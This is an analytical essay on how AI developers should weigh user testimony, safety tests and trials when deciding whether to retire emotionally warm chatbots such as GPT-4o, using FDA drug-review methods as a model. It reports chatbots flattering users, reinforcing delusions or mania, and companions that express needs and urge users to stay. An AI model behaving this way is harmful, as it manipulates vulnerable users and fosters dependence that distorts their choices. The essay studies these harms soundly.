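These tests don't measure what happens after the conversation ends. Suppose two lonely people receive the same reply encouraging them to talk to someone they trust, and it passes the test both times. One of them calls her sister, while the other feels brushed off and moves to a companion app with weaker safeguards.

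Compliance with policy is therefore a surrogate measure, like the dystrophin levels that the FDA accepted as a sign that eteplirsen might help boys with muscular dystrophy. It is a sensible one because a model that affirms delusions is unlikely to be good for people who have them, but someone still has to check whether users fare better. OpenAI already runs live experiments that compare users of different versions of a model. However, the measurements it published for the GPT-5.1 launch covered the quality of the model's responses, not users' later wellbeing.

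### Clinicians and advisers

OpenAI relies heavily on clinicians to decide what a good response is. Its Global Physician Network includes nearly 300 doctors and psychologists who have practiced in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped with the October 2025 update by writing ideal answers, rating responses or advising on the general approach.

Clinicians judging whether the same response was desirable agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Two people who each called half of the responses undesirable at random would agree 50% of the time. An AI grader's score of 97% thus shows close agreement with OpenAI's policy on questions where experts often differ.

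OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), released in September, presents a public test that the company developed with more than 80 licensed experts. The test covers emergencies as well as everyday matters such as stress and difficult relationships. Many of GPT-4o's supporters used the model to talk about such everyday matters, which most earlier tests of crisis safety did not cover.

OpenAI also has a well-being council. The members listed in OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) are researchers and health experts who study subjects such as children's use of technology, digital treatment for depression and how people relate to machines. Some had already advised OpenAI on parental controls, including the wording of messages telling parents their child may be in distress. The council advises on policy, but OpenAI remains responsible for decisions.

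None of the council's listed members represents users or bereaved families, whereas the EMA gives patient representatives votes on several of its committees. Mental health experts can recognize dangers that users miss, but a developer cannot learn from that expertise what a disabled user loses when a familiar model disappears. One council member, the computer scientist Munmun De Choudhury, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o was very sycophantic and "kept a lot of people glued to it". People who felt the model had helped them would probably have described that attachment differently.

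### Anthropic, Google, Character.AI and Replika

In August 2026, Transluce, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, published the broadest comparison of developers. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymized information about how real users discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude, which it used to make the simulations more realistic. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave it special access to compare their consumer chatbots with the versions that software developers use.

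In Transluce's test, GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 reinforced delusions or mania in 69% to 82% of the relevant conversations, compared with about 2% to 36% for the newest models. GPT-4o was not unusual for its generation in this test. However, Transluce could test the older models only through developer APIs, and Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved very differently in ChatGPT, so the results may not apply to the consumer versions. For the newer models, Transluce found that the consumer versions were not generally safer, except that they displayed banners with sources of help.

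Transluce also published its transcripts, a dataset on how people use ChatGPT and Claude for mental health, and a template of its agreements with the companies. Outside researchers can therefore check its work, which they cannot do with OpenAI's internal estimates.

In June 2025 Anthropic reported that about 2.9% of Claude conversations involved emotional support, advice or companionship. Users' language tended to become slightly more positive as these conversations went on, but Anthropic cautioned that it had not measured lasting effects. In December 2025 it used an AI interviewer to ask roughly 81,000 people what they hoped for and feared from AI, and it published the results in March 2026. Such interviews can uncover needs the company had not thought of, though the participants were volunteers who already used Claude.

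In November 2025 Anthropic also made an unusual promise to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, and to interview each model before retiring it. One reason it gave was that some users value a particular model's character. In a trial interview, the model's answers included a request for more support for such users, and Anthropic published guidance on switching models. It retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 but kept it available to paying subscribers. This protects users from a sudden loss, but interviewing a model does not replace asking the people who rely on it.

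Character.AI and Replika both cited outside accounts when announcing major changes. When Character.AI decided in October 2025 to bar users under 18 from open-ended chat, it cited news reports and feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents. Replika's chief executive, Eugenia Kuyda, referred to users' stories of loss when she let earlier users return to the old version in March 2023. Those stories clearly affected the decision, but they were about the harm of the change, not the benefit of the original version.

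### Whether testimony reaches the decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's quick return of GPT-4o in August 2025 shows that user testimony can influence the company. Users posted their testimony on Reddit and other public sites, and it succeeded because of its volume and because it embarrassed OpenAI. This favors large groups that are good at attracting attention. A few people with an unusual disability could have stronger evidence and get no response.

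OpenAI's description of how it reviews models before release includes no step for evidence from user groups, and its announcement of the well-being council doesn't explain how such groups could submit any. FDA's procedure is imperfect, but its reviewers fill in a public table showing which patient data they considered. #keep4o supporters have no comparable document to consult, and neither do parents who want to know whether OpenAI considered the Human Line Project's cases.

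Users' attachment affected how OpenAI carried out the final retirement. To Vima reports that staff discussed how to announce it respectfully because they expected some users to be upset. OpenAI said it had consulted its council about supporting people who were attached to its models, and it published a help page acknowledging that the change could frustrate people who had relied on the model in stressful times. But its public explanation for retiring the model relied on usage figures and didn't discuss the testimony about benefit or harm.

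People who report harm can sue, which forces the company to respond, while supporters of the model have no equivalent route. In its February 2026 update, OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgment because early court filings often leave out important circumstances. That request is fair, but the same caution applies to a company's summary of its data, which outsiders cannot check against the original conversations.

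### Revenue and liability

Attached users are valuable customers. If 100,000 people kept a $20 subscription only for GPT-4o, they would bring in $24 million a year:

100,000 × $20 × 12 = $24 million

That is less than 0.2% of the about $13 billion OpenAI took in during 2025, so subscription income alone gave the company little reason to keep the old model. It has a larger commercial interest in how it trains new ones. The warmth that made some people devoted to GPT-4o also appealed to many others, and a company that wants more daily users has a reason to reward whatever brings them back when it trains a model.

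When OpenAI restored GPT-4o, this interest conflicted with the company's own safety data. Later that August, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer inadequate responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. OpenAI still offered GPT-4o to paying subscribers until February 2026, though from September it reduced the danger by rerouting sensitive conversations.

Safety measures do not always reduce user approval. OpenAI tested safety summaries, which are meant to help ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only over time, and users showed no meaningful preference between everyday responses with and without them. A developer can add a safeguard like this at little commercial cost, but it is harder to give up a trait that users enjoy.

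Liability creates the opposite pressure. The family of someone who died can sue for damages, but a user who lost a helpful chatbot would usually struggle to bring a similar claim. A company worried mainly about lawsuits might therefore withdraw a model that does more good than harm. Legal risk may also discourage it from studying harm closely, because plaintiffs can use its findings to argue that it knew of the danger. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for some of the families suing OpenAI, already makes that argument. But avoiding such research is also legally risky, since a court may ask why a company with so much data failed to investigate.

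## How should a developer combine the evidence and decide?

When FDA reviews a drug, it judges whether the benefits outweigh the risks for the intended users. FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) describes a form with rows for the condition, existing treatments, the drug's benefits, and its risks and ways to manage them. Reviewers enter the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions in another. They then weigh everything together in words, without calculating a score.

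A developer could use the same form for a warm chatbot, but would first have to decide whose benefits and risks to judge. FDA judges a drug for the patients and uses listed on its label. A general-purpose chatbot has no such label, and one person may use it for spreadsheets while another turns to it when suicidal. The table covers isolated or distressed people who talk to a warm model for support.

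| | What testimony can supply | What needs systematic study | What is still largely unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | What isolation or a crisis is like | How many users are isolated or distressed | How these users fare over several years |
| Alternatives | Why friends, therapy or newer models failed someone | Whether people do better with another model, a human or no AI | How well the alternatives work for attached or disabled users |
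| Benefits | Which uses matter, and how they feel | Effects on loneliness, health and daily tasks | Lasting benefit to attached, disabled or suicidal users |
| Risks | Rare events and how they unfolded | Rates of harm compared with similar people | How often the model causes severe harm |
| Managing the risks | How much a safeguard disrupts someone's life | Whether the safeguard changes what happens to users | Which safeguards prevent severe harm |

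Two recent trials provide evidence for the row on alternatives. The experiment by Li and colleagues compared texting a peer, texting a chatbot, and writing one sentence a day in a journal. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), which describes the results for 296 students, the chatbot helped no more than the journal did.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the alternative of having no AI. They randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked 36 services in their browsers. Those who stopped for two weeks became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the others and saw more people in person, but their emotional state did not clearly change. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help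 they would otherwise have sought from AI.

The effect was small, and it may not apply to people who depend on a chatbot for support. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and every participant had said they would give up AI for $40 a week. People who would refuse that offer are probably more like those who campaign for GPT-4o.

For the row on risks, *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, found that nearly 44% of vulnerable users had lower and more volatile moods during and after use. Among mildly distressed users, the benefit mostly faded within a day, and their mood then got worse. But people may turn to a companion when they are already getting worse, which would produce the same pattern.

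A developer could conclude from the evidence so far that extra warmth has little lasting benefit for the average adult and makes them somewhat more attached to the model. It cannot yet draw conclusions about isolated or distressed users, because nobody has measured the largest benefits or the worst harms. The FDA accepts more uncertainty when a condition is serious and patients lack alternatives. But if the agency cannot identify which patients would benefit, it will not approve a drug that would do more harm than good overall, even if some patients want it. The decision about GPT-4o therefore depends largely on whether newer and apparently safer models work as well for the people who relied on it.

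### Why the number of testimonials matters so little

Suppose 300,000 people use a model every day. If it helps 60% of them, that is 180,000 people, and if it helps 20%, that is 60,000. A campaign that collects 5,000 testimonials needs about 3% of the people helped in the first case and 8% in the second. Either rate is easy to imagine, so the campaign's size is weak evidence of whether the model helps most of its users or few.

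A likelihood ratio expresses how strongly evidence favors one possibility over another:

likelihood ratio = chance of the evidence if the model helps 60% ÷ chance of the evidence if it helps 20%

odds afterward = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

To calculate the likelihood ratio, we assume that the share of grateful users who join a campaign is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 20%. A campaign of at least 5,000 users would then have an 86% chance of forming around the more helpful model and a 58% chance around the less helpful one. The likelihood ratio is 86 ÷ 58, or about 1.5. Someone who had thought the two possibilities equally likely should now think there is a 60% chance that the model is the more helpful one.

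The ratio would be only 1.07 for an archive of 1,070 testimonials, like the one #keep4o presented. Volume becomes informative when a campaign's size approaches the number of people the less helpful model could have helped. If that number were 60,000, a campaign of 70,000 users whom the model had really helped would be impossible.

#### Accounts that carry more information

The content of an account can be much more informative than the number of accounts. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a user says that her AI companion's support improved her mood and helped her take her medication. With her permission, a developer or researcher could check the claim about medication against her prescription refill dates.

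Suppose that refills became more regular for 50% of people who make this claim if companions really help, and for 20% if they don't. A confirmed case would then have a likelihood ratio of 2.5, and three unconnected cases together would have a ratio of about 16:

2.5 × 2.5 × 2.5 ≈ 16

Letters based on one template would not multiply in this way. Researchers would also have to choose which accounts to check before seeing any records. Otherwise a campaign could submit only accounts from people whose refills had improved.

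Details that don't serve a campaign's purpose are informative too. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a woman who told her chatbot, "You saved me and helped keep me alive." She later told it she felt guilty for not spending more time with it. Her account includes both a benefit and a harm, and campaigners on either side would have little reason to invent the one that weakens their case.

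Unexpected agreement among users who don't know each other is also worth investigating. If users in several countries independently complain that a model changed on the same day, and the company's records show an unannounced update that day, their complaints are good evidence about the model's behavior, but they don't establish whether the old version was better for anyone's health.

### A procedure for weighing testimony

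Imagine that a patient group sends a developer 2,000 accounts from people who say a warm model keeps them well between therapy sessions. The developer could handle them in six steps:

1. Sort the claims. Separate what people felt, what the model did, what they think it caused, what risks they accept, and what happened when they lost it. One account may contain several of these, as the woman's rescue and guilt show.
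2. Record who collected the accounts, how they found people, who paid and what decision they want. Apply the same rule to groups that report harm and to researchers.
3. Look for missing witnesses. These include users who got no benefit, people who stopped, and families of people who died. The developer can invite a random sample from its own account records.
4. Turn the claims into questions with measurable answers. "It keeps me well" could become a question about missed appointments, medication, emergency visits and scores on a depression questionnaire.
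5. Run the study, after writing down which results would lead to which decision.
6. Publish how each input counted, including the reasons for setting any of it aside.

For the second step, readers need to know who funded the research, although funding does not make it wrong. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) discloses that Microsoft AI paid for its human annotation study and that one author works for Microsoft, which makes the Copilot chatbots. A UK government fund paid for the simulations. A developer that discounts a survey by #keep4o supporters should examine a study by its own employees just as closely.

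People missing from organized testimony are often easier to find than developers might assume. When Zhang and colleagues contacted Character.AI users again after about a year, 108 of the 439 who responded had stopped using chatbots. These former users can explain whether they stopped because they felt better, got bored or were harmed, although the many people who did not respond may have different reasons.

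For the sixth step, a developer could publish a table like FDA's with each retirement notice, giving campaigners information they currently lack. The table could include the column that consultants recommended, showing how reviewers used each kind of data. Users who said a model cured their depression might then learn that the company treated their accounts as a reason to run a trial, and what the trial found.

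### A trial for people who say the model helps them

The trials of warm chatbots mostly enrolled people who had not sought one out. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) suggests that choice matters, so these trials might underestimate the benefit to people who sought a companion. A randomized withdrawal trial would instead recruit users who already believe the model helps them.

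The FDA's guidance on selecting patients for trials describes a method in which researchers randomly assign patients who seem to have responded to a drug either to continue it or to switch to placebo. One such trial tested sodium oxybate for cataplexy, which causes sudden muscle weakness, in 55 people who had already taken the drug for 7 to 44 months. Over two weeks, the median number of attacks rose by 21 in the placebo group and did not change in the group that continued. A similar trial of only 28 patients provided evidence that nifedipine prevented a type of chest pain.

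Researchers could run a blind test of a warm model with consenting adults who had used it for at least six months. Half would keep the model and half would get a newer one behind the same interface. Researchers would measure wellbeing and the specific benefits people claimed, such as phone calls made or days at work.

The trial need not be large. With the usual statistical conventions:

people per group = 15.7 ÷ d²

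Here d is the smallest difference that the researchers want to detect, in standard deviations. To detect a difference of 0.3, about the average advantage of antidepressants over placebo, they would need 175 people per group, or about 440 in total if a fifth dropped out. A much smaller trial could detect a large benefit. If the model caused the 4.1-point gain in the #keep4o survey (about 1.7 standard deviations), and people lost all of it when they switched, a trial with 20 people per group would almost certainly detect the loss.

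#### What the results could and could not show

Even someone like Ben would feel distress at losing the model, so researchers should judge lasting benefit mainly by how people are doing several months later. If those who switched had recovered and were doing as well as those who hadn't, the newer model would be an adequate replacement for most of them. If they were still worse off, OpenAI would have much better evidence for keeping the older model than any number of testimonials could provide.

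The result would not apply to people who have never used the model, because the trial would leave out everyone who had tried it and disliked it. People who seem to benefit can also be wrong about whether the benefits outweigh the harms. FDA gives the example of CAST, a trial of two drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Researchers admitted only patients whose irregular beats had fallen by at least 70% on the drugs, but the drugs more than doubled their death rate. Similarly, a chatbot could relieve someone's loneliness every evening while making their life worse. A chatbot trial would therefore have to measure sleep, relationships and signs of delusion as well as the benefits users reported.

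#### Ethical limits

Researchers should not take a model away from someone who is actively suicidal, or keep a delusional person on a model suspected of reinforcing the delusion, so the trial could not test the strongest claims on either side. It would also need clinicians who could contact participants, and a rule for ending someone's participation if their condition worsened. Withdrawal trials of drugs similarly let patients leave as soon as their symptoms return to a specified severity.

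Consent is harder to judge when people are attached to the product, because some might agree to a trial only for the chance to keep the model. Payment can also pressure people. Zhao and colleagues offered $80 for completing two weeks without AI, which is modest for many people but might sway someone who badly needs money. People who refuse to risk losing the model would be missing from the trial, and they may be the most dependent users or the ones who benefit most.

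A trial would have been easier for OpenAI to justify while GPT-4o was still in ChatGPT, because half the participants would have kept a model they already had. A trial now would have to return a withdrawn model to some people and expose them to its risks again.

### Options between keeping and withdrawing

A developer has options between leaving a model alone and removing it. The FDA often approves drugs at a lower dose, for a narrower group or with extra precautions. The table lists comparable measures for a warm chatbot.

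| Option | Evidence that would justify it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adjustable warmth | A less warm setting preserves the benefit and reduces harm | People at risk may choose the warmest setting |
| Warnings | People who see them act differently and fare better | Someone in a delusion may ignore them |
| Age limits | Minors face more risk or cannot weigh it well | Vulnerable adults remain exposed |
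| Screened access | A test identifies most people who would be harmed | The test excludes many people who would be safe |
| Staged retirement | Most users do as well with a replacement, or continued harm outweighs their loss | Some users lose something they can't replace |

#### Warmth settings and warnings

OpenAI already offers controls for warmth and enthusiasm. These let users choose the tone they prefer, but they may improve safety less than their name would lead people to expect. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warm versions raised people's reliance on the model by about 3 points out of 100 compared with cold versions, while discussing emotional subjects instead of politics raised it by almost 9 points. Making the chatbot sound more formal would leave most of the effect of the subject in place. A developer should test separately whether people value the affection, the humor or the agreement,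 and remove sycophancy even from the warmest setting.

Warnings suit risks that users can recognize and avoid. The FDA is more willing to accept a drug's risk when patients can tell early whether it helps and stop if it does not. A chatbot could similarly suggest a two-week break and explain that a few bad days at the start would not prove the chatbot had been helping. But patients taking alosetron had trouble telling warning signs from their original illness, and a person becoming manic may feel better than ever. Before relying on a warning, a developer should show that it changes users' outcomes, not just that users clicked through it.

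#### Age limits

The main experiments enrolled adults, so the case for protecting minors relies less on trials than on the idea that children are less able to judge a risk and should not have to bear it while adults gather evidence.

California acted on this idea in September 2026 with a law named after Adam Raine. Its main duties begin in July 2027. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that operators of companion chatbots will have to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. The definition of a companion chatbot will probably cover some general-purpose chatbots. According to the California State Senate's *A Victory for Children*, operators that let children use their chatbots must take reasonable measures to prevent excessive flattery and manipulation that fosters reliance.

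Whether an age limit works depends on the quality of the age check. California will not accept a user's own statement of age. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that New York's new law requires several methods, at least one of which cannot depend on a government ID. OpenAI has introduced software that predicts whether a user is under 18. Any such system will misclassify some adults, so a developer should give them a way to appeal.

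#### Screened access

Screening would be the closest equivalent to alosetron's return for patients with severe disease, but nobody has a reliable test for whom a chatbot will harm. Suppose 3,000 of 300,000 users are at high risk. A test that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else would exclude 2,400 high-risk users and miss 600. It would also exclude 29,700 users who were not at high risk, or about 12 of every 13 people excluded.

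Asking about past psychosis would also miss people like the 17 Vanderbilt patients who were having their first episode. The people most likely to be harmed may include those most likely to benefit, a possibility that FDA tells its drug reviewers to consider. An isolated person might gain the most from a supportive conversation but have nobody to notice if the chatbot starts to reinforce a delusion. Screening would therefore make sense only after research finds predictors of harm that don't simply exclude lonely, disabled or mentally ill people.

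#### Staged retirement

If a developer removes a model from randomly chosen groups in turn, it can pause or restore access when later results show a serious and lasting loss. This is usually possible because retirement rarely means deletion, according to Caswell (2026), in *Where do old AI models go when they die?*

A developer could not take back a model's weights after publishing them. 量子位 describes a supporter's October 2026 proposal for an archive policy under which OpenAI would release retired models without their training data or internal tools. Storing the weights would keep the option of publishing open while research continues.

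### Acting before the studies finish

A developer cannot wait for a six-month trial when someone reports that a model is encouraging suicide. How much evidence it needs depends on what users would lose if the suspicion were wrong:

minimum probability for acting = L ÷ (L + H)

Whether to restrict a model depends on how likely the suspicion is to be correct, how much net harm the restriction would prevent if it is, and how much users would lose if it isn't. Suppose an unnecessary restriction would reduce users' wellbeing by 1 unit and a necessary one would prevent a net loss of 9. The developer should act if it thinks the suspicion has more than a 10% chance of being correct. If withdrawing the model would reduce wellbeing by 9 units if the suspicion is wrong and prevent a net loss of 9 if it is right, the probability would have to exceed 50%. Nobody can measure wellbeing this precisely, but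 the calculation shows why evidence that justifies a small change might not justify a withdrawal.

Some changes take almost nothing away from users. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests how chatbots respond when a user describes being cut off from other people and almost totally dependent on the chatbot. It uses extreme cases so that encouraging the user would be wrong whether or not AI companionship is good for most people. A developer can fix this behavior without waiting for the dispute over GPT-4o to be settled.

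Crisis protocols belong in the same category. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that all 12 laws require providers to detect suicidal thoughts and direct people to help. Oregon's law also requires providers to use clinical expertise in deciding what the chatbot does if someone remains suicidal after being directed to help.

A developer can also reasonably close a suspect model to new users early on, because they have no attachment to it yet. For existing users, a temporary restriction needs a published end date as well as a study, or a company could withdraw the model permanently while still calling the restriction temporary.

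### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Drug regulation offers useful methods, but chatbots differ from drugs in ways that affect how well those methods work.

The most important difference is that an AI developer decides for itself whether to release a model. It also runs the tests and chooses which results to publish. Drug companies run most trials of their own products, but FDA can examine the data and refuse approval. Inviting outside researchers to analyze the AI developer's data would help, as it did when FDA had independent specialists reclassify the suicidal events in antidepressant trials, but the developer could still ignore their findings.

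Developers also don't need a regulator's approval to release a chatbot for most uses. This can put cautious companies at a disadvantage. *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being* (2026) describes Woebot, a therapy chatbot that once operated in more than 120 countries. Woebot shut down while seeking FDA approval, partly because the FDA had not worked out how to regulate such a system and partly because it competed with language models whose makers had not sought approval.

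California's new law will narrow this gap for children by requiring operators to assess the risks before they release a new or substantially changed companion chatbot, and to submit to independent audits. But operators will make the assessment themselves and will not need the state's permission to launch, so monitoring after release matters even more than it does for drugs. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) calls on AI companies to monitor mental health risks whether or not they intend their models for clinical use.

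Models also change faster than researchers can study them. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025 and removed it from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. A six-month trial that started on release day would still have been running when the model was removed. *Advancing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare Through Meta-Research* (2026) notes that drugs have a stable composition, while an AI system changes and depends on its setting. The paper adds that researchers can still measure an AI system's effects without knowing exactly which part caused them.

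Researchers can partly solve this problem by studying traits that recur across models, as Kirk and colleagues did with warmth. They could then run short tests to check whether each new release has the trait to a similar degree. A developer should also keep a fixed version of the model available throughout a trial.

#### A product that can influence its witnesses

A painkiller can make someone want more of it, but an AI companion can also ask its user to stay. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), users describe AI companions that expressed needs of their own and asked for reassurance. Some users felt obliged to care for the companion and protect the relationship. If such a user later campaigned to save the companion, their testimony might come partly from an obligation that the product had created.

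Even routine use may change what people want. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports that the 981 participants in the 28-day trial of GPT-4o preferred human emotional support at the start but moved toward AI over the month. As with the changes in loneliness, the trial could not show that the chatbot caused this shift, and a change in stated preference may not affect whom people turn to. But if use changes preferences, a preference study of current users will partly measure the product's influence on them.

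A developer should ask people what risks they would accept from a warm model at three points: before they start using it, while they use it, and after a break. With users' permission, the developer should also search conversations for cases where the model encouraged them to defend it or discouraged them from leaving. If the developer finds any, it should stop the behavior before counting those users' testimony as an independent preference.

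### Autonomy, precaution and distrust

Many users would object that adults should decide for themselves. 量子位 quotes a supporter of GPT-4o who says the campaign's persistence is not stubbornness, delusion or illness. OpenAI also endorsed "the principle of treating adults like adults" when it announced the model's retirement. People take emotional risks in friendships and romances without asking a company to prove that the benefits exceed the harms. A user with few other sources of support may reasonably accept a risk that others would refuse.

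This is a good reason to offer settings, honest warnings and continued access instead of a ban when the risk falls mainly on an informed user. But users need information that only the developer has, and a model that pleads with them to stay can interfere with their choice. A break may help them reconsider. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who had gone without AI for two weeks reported using it less than other participants two weeks later, although usage logs showed no clear difference. If someone has seen the evidence, taken a break and still wants the warmer model, the developer should need a stronger reason to refuse. Respecting autonomy requires a company to explain why it is taking a model away, but not to run every old model forever.

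People who favor precaution would reply that a company should withdraw a model as soon as it has a credible link to suicide, because no amount of convenience can compensate for a death. This argument is strong when applied to new users and children, who would lose little, and to any behavior with an easy substitute. It is weaker for established users, because sudden withdrawal might also endanger some of them. A precautionary policy therefore has to consider possible deaths from withdrawing the model as well as from keeping it. If the evidence suggests that keeping the model is more dangerous than withdrawing it through a careful transition, the developer should withdraw it without waiting for certainty.

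Others would distrust the whole procedure because a company could use testimony when it supports a profitable product, demand trials when it does not, and present the result as scientific. This distrust has already affected lawmaking. An analysis by a California State Assembly committee describes a ballot measure on chatbots that OpenAI introduced with Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. Critics wanted legislators to write the rules through the normal process instead, and the two organizations paused the effort.

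Publishing the decision rule before a study begins would make selective use of evidence easier to detect, especially if outside researchers held the data and could publish without the company's approval. But it would not force the company to act on the result. Even California's audits will give the public only a limited view, because the state attorney general can obtain an audit report only for cause and will have to keep it confidential, according to CalMatters (2026). Where severe harm is possible, distrust of companies is therefore a good argument for a regulator that can demand the data, publish its reasons and order a company to act.
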